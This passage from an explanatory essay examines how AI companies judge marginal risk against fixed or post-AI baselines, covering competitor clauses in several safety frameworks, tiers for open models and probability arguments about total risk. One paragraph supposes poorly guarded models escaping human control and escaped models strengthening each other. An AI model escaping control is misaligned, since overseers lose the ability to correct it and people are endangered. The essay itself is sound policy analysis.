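| 20th | 5% | 165% |

With a fixed baseline and the same 10% limit, the second release would already have failed.

The 20 releases could all come from one company. Koessler and colleagues point out that it is often unclear whether the baseline includes a company's own earlier models. If it does, each release raises the baseline and makes the next one easier to justify.

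David Krueger, an AI researcher who objects to this use of marginal risk, adds that a company can pass such a test by taking smaller steps. A release that raised the risk by 15% would fail, but three that each raised it by just under 5% would pass, even though the total increase would be about the same. Increases from different companies also compound, so if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% a month, it grows by about 10% a month and more than triples in a year.

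The risk need not grow like this, because defences improve too. If better screening of DNA orders and faster software fixes cut it by 5% after each release, the risk would end slightly below where it started. But a company that compares its new model only with the latest ones would not find out whether the risk had risen or fallen. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" problem, in which the absolute risk rises across the industry without anyone detecting it.

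### The case for counting existing AI

Suppose 2% of hostile beginners could complete some dangerous task with pre-AI tools, and 6% could do it with a model that anyone can download for free. A company then develops an equally capable model. Even if the company adds perfect safeguards, beginners can use the free model, so 6% succeed with or without the safeguards. The new model does triple the success rate compared with the pre-AI baseline, but restricting it would protect nobody.

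Safeguards also have drawbacks. They sometimes block vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, and they use computing power and staff time. In August 2026, OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring of models in training and testing used about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitored. The company had also paused part of its training for two weeks to improve security.

The Frontier Model Forum gives two more reasons against a fixed baseline. Careful developers might fall behind less careful ones, and threats change for reasons unrelated to AI. For instance, if DNA synthesis becomes much cheaper, a 2021 baseline no longer describes what an attacker could do without AI.

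In a broader version of the argument about falling behind, Anthropic says that if one company paused to improve safety while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for. The argument works only if the company is more careful than those that would overtake it, and every company has an incentive to believe that it is.

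### Open models and the tiers proposed for them

The case for a post-AI baseline is strongest when the existing model is open, because nobody can withdraw it. A closed model's owner could strengthen its safeguards at any time, which would make a competitor's weak safeguards matter again.

Tse and colleagues apply the idea to new open models. Their 2026 framework matches the precautions to how a model compares with the best closed ones:

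| Ability of the new open model | Proposed precautions |
|---|---|
| Above the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About equal to them | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simpler tests and self-governance by the industry and community |

These tiers save effort on models that add little, but two equally capable models can pose very different risks. Suppose 20% of hostile beginners would succeed using a closed model without safeguards, but its safeguards reduce this to 3%. An equally capable open model, whose safeguards people can remove, would raise the rate from 3% to 20%. The open model would belong in the middle tier even though it added 17 percentage points.

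Tse and colleagues allow for this in other parts of the framework. They recommend testing what an attacker could get out of an open model after retraining it, and treating open models as dangerous at a lower level of ability than closed ones. They then sort releases into green, yellow and red zones by the risk that remains. Developers would release green models in full, restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, and hold back red ones. Their example of a staged release is GLM-5.3, which went first to security partners for testing and then to more users through an online service. Its weights were released only after the safety tests were complete.

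An open release also changes the post-AI baseline permanently. If a developer misjudges a model's risk and releases it openly, every other company can cite that model to justify weaker safeguards on its own models. The framework warns that small increases can compound over successive releases, and calls for developers to review their thresholds periodically.

### What companies may do when a competitor is careless

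In October 2025, Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI examined the safety frameworks of 13 organisations. At least six of them (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) indicated that they considered competitors' models when judging marginal risk. The researchers note that this is unusual. A regulator would be unlikely to let an airline relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more passengers.

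OpenAI's clause, the most detailed, says that OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the facts and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer and share information showing that it is. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it was new. The clause is part of the framework that OpenAI was still applying to its Astra model in September 2026.

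The condition that OpenAI stay more protective than the other developer requires little. If a reckless developer's safeguards stopped 10% of dangerous requests, OpenAI could cut its own from 95% to 11% and still meet the condition. The decision would then depend almost entirely on OpenAI's judgement that the overall risk would hardly change.

Google DeepMind removed one competitor clause from its safety framework in September 2025 but kept others. The company may apply weaker security to a model if publicly available models with similar abilities have weaker security, since a thief would gain little by stealing the model. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the revised framework also lets the company justify a release by comparing the added risk with competitors' models. The reviewers lowered its score for defining how much risk is acceptable, partly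 for this reason.

### Three things a company would have to show

Williams and colleagues break the case for weaker safeguards into three steps:

1. **The other model has crossed a capability threshold.** Companies find this hard to establish even for their own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stronger protections it came with. A competitor's published results may be incomplete, exaggerated or based on different tests.
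2. **The other model lacks equivalent safeguards.** Companies keep some safeguards secret, and testing a model from outside may not reveal them. Different techniques can also give equal protection. Few companies can measure even their own safeguards rigorously.
3. **Weaker safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk.** The company has to decide how large an increase is "meaningful", then work out which safeguards it could relax, and by how much, without exceeding that.

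For deliberate misuse, the last step holds only if attackers know about the other model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using both. Williams and colleagues doubt the first two conditions and think the third is unlikely to hold. A criminal may know only the most famous chatbot, or be unable to run a large open model. Using both models may help if one is good at planning an attack and the other at writing the code for it.

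The argument mostly fails for accidents. Suppose a chatbot without certain safeguards gives medical advice that seriously harms one user in a million. If a competitor with 50 million users drops those safeguards, about 50 people are harmed. If a company with 100 million users then does the same, about another 100 are harmed. The competitor's decision does not make the second one less harmful, because most of these 100 people would not otherwise have asked the competitor's chatbot.

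Loss of control is similar. If one poorly guarded model has a 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one of two such models escapes is about 2%, assuming the escapes are independent. Escaped models might also make each other more dangerous.

An error at any step could lead a company to weaken safeguards that were still protecting people. Companies are under competitive pressure to err in that direction because safeguards are expensive and can delay a release. Williams and colleagues also warn that a post-AI baseline lets the least responsible company set the standard for everyone else.

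### Anthropic's Appendix A

Anthropic's 2025 policy had a clause much like OpenAI's, which allowed weaker safeguards on the grounds that the company's own contribution to the risk would be small. It rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its competitors from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry and will not promise to follow alone. Appendix A of the current version, from July 2026, sets out when competitors' behaviour would commit it to more:

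| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay as needed to do so |
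| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily delay |

A "highly capable" model is one that crosses Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. None of these commitments requires a delay when a careless competitor is close behind, which is when a company would feel most pressure to hurry. Anthropic says it would still strongly consider a pause in cases the table does not cover.

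Suppose two careful companies are level with each other, both have this policy, and neither can verify the other's safety measures. Because neither has a lead or strong evidence that the other is safe, the policy doesn't require either to wait. Both would have to wait if they could see that the other was careful. Koessler and colleagues described a more general form of this problem in 2024. If companies count the risk they expect from competitors' future systems, each may act recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

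If Anthropic relies on its competitors' risks to justify going ahead when the industry's total risk is high, it must publish what it knows about their models and safeguards, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and describe its efforts to get governments to act. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

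### Meta's test and harms with several sufficient causes

Meta's 2025 framework takes the post-AI baseline furthest. Its test is whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, and a model reaches the critical level only if the scenario would not occur without "this particular model". Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies this test in practice.

Read literally, the test can clear every model in a dangerous set. Suppose two companies release models that could each guide a terrorist group through an attack. If either model were unavailable, the group would use the other. Because neither model is unique, the test counts neither as critical, even though the attack could not happen without at least one of them.

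Williams and colleagues compare this with someone who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two was enough to cause a fatal cancer. Taking away any one mine would not have prevented the illness, but some courts would still hold all five liable for failing to protect the worker. Lawyers use the "but-for" test to determine whether a harm would have happened anyway, and some legal systems abandon it when several parties contribute to the same harm.

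### Is other people's recklessness an excuse?

Krueger's main objection is moral. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. Its managers learn that another laboratory is equally careless. The other laboratory's carelessness does not make their own conduct acceptable, and Krueger thinks the same is true of AI companies. He thinks they should be cooperating to prevent anyone from building systems that pose unacceptable risks, and that a rule excusing each company because others pose similar risks makes this harder.

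The laboratory example is a weaker objection to using marginal risk than it looks. Two such laboratories have about a 2% chance of starting a pandemic in a given month, so the second adds almost as much risk as the first, and someone judging by marginal risk would condemn it too. A company is excused under the post-AI baseline only if the same harm would happen without its model because people would use another one instead.

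Krueger also argued that with three to ten leading developers, each one's marginal risk should be only three to ten times smaller than the total. If the total is a serious chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is still unacceptable.

A commenter replied that the marginal share could be far smaller than that. In the commenter's example, each of three developers has an independent 80% chance of building AI powerful enough to kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has a 90% chance of failing to align it, that is, to make it act as people intend. If the first system is aligned, it prevents others from causing a catastrophe later. With *n* developers, the total risk is:

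(1 − 0.2ⁿ) × 0.9

| Developers | Chance that at least one builds it | Total risk | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 percentage points to the risk, less than a tenth of an equal share, because one of the other two would almost certainly have built the system anyway. But any of the three can regard itself as the third. If each compares the current world with one in which it alone stops, all three correctly calculate a marginal risk of 2.88 points. Their figures add up to 8.64 points, but the three developers together create a risk of 89.28%. None of them counts the remaining 80 points or so, which would also disappear if all three stopped.

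Krueger accepted the correction and noted that his estimate is more accurate when the risk is smaller. If each of three developers had only a 1% chance of building the system, the total risk would be about 2.7%, and the third developer would add about 0.9 percentage points, close to a third of the total.

The commenter agreed that the calculation ignores how developers influence each other. If a third company's arrival makes everyone hurry, raising the chance of failing at alignment from 85% to 90%, the total risk rises from 81.6% to 89.28%. The newcomer has then added 7.68 points instead of 2.88. A company that weakens its safeguards might likewise encourage others to do the same, and a calculation that holds their behaviour fixed would leave this out.

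The commenter's scenario is deliberately simple and its probabilities are not forecasts, but it shows that a company can be right that stopping alone would achieve little even when the total risk is intolerable. A company's marginal risk is relevant to its own decision because it can decide only for itself, but a government, which can restrain all three companies at once, needs to know the total.

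### Fixing the date

Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about the factors behind the risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Someone has to track the total risk to know when that is, and the most direct way is to use a baseline with a fixed date.

However, a fixed baseline becomes less useful for comparing models as AI improves. Once every leading model helps beginners far more than the tools of 2021 did, they all cross the threshold, and the baseline no longer shows whether a new model makes matters worse. The Frontier Model Forum also doubts that companies could keep to a fixed baseline without standards that bind the whole industry.

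Testing people without AI also becomes harder once everyone uses it. Researchers can block chatbots in a laboratory, but they cannot undo the effects of participants' earlier AI use. Suppose beginners in 2021 would have succeeded 6% of the time, while today's beginners succeed 12% of the time with AI and only 4% without it, because they never learned to search the scientific literature themselves. Researchers would find that AI triples today's success rate, although the rate with AI is only double the 2021 rate. Experiments could also understate AI's effect, because many web pages now contain advice that AI helped to write, and participants without chatbots can still read it. The problem will get worse as more participants have grown up with AI.

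Researchers could block newer web pages and recruit people who were trained before chatbots, but those people will grow older and more experienced. They could also store the results of trials run now and compare later groups with them. That comparison would lose the main advantage of a randomised trial, because a difference between the groups could come from better equipment or better-educated participants instead of AI.

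### Capping the total

A cap on absolute risk would not need a comparison group. The European code of practice has a version of this. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), companies that sign the code must set clear and measurable thresholds for how much of each systemic risk is acceptable. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that definitions of acceptable risk were underdeveloped across the industry.

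Estimates of the total risk are also very uncertain. Righetti's 90% range for the yearly chance of an AI-assisted epidemic ran from 0.15% to nearly 13%, so the risk could be well below a cap of 1% or far above it.

A cap for each company would not limit the total either. If ten companies each kept their risk just under 1%, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be almost 10%. A cap for the whole industry would solve this, but someone would have to divide it among the companies and decide what a newcomer may do when the others have used it up. Voluntary caps may not last. Anthropic says its earlier policy committed it to reduce its own models' absolute risk to acceptable levels whatever other developers did, and that it changed this because no single company controls the overall risk.

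### Reporting both comparisons

A company could also publish both figures. In the earlier example, 2% of beginners succeed with the technology of 2021, 6% with existing models and 7% with a new one. The company would report an increase of five percentage points over the technology of 2021 and one point over existing models, so readers could see the small increase from the new model as well as the large total.

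The small step from 6% to 7% would be extremely hard to measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, researchers would need about 9,500 people in each group, compared with about 270 for the rise from 2% to 7%. A trial of normal size that compares a new model with existing ones will therefore usually find no significant difference, even if each new model is slightly more dangerous than the last. If companies treated that result as evidence of no added risk, the risk could keep accumulating even if every trial were properly conducted.

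A company that publishes both figures also still has to decide which one should determine a release, and it could act on the smaller. Anthropic already promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if they add little to the risk from competitors' models. Under its policy, it could publish that acknowledgment and still release the model.
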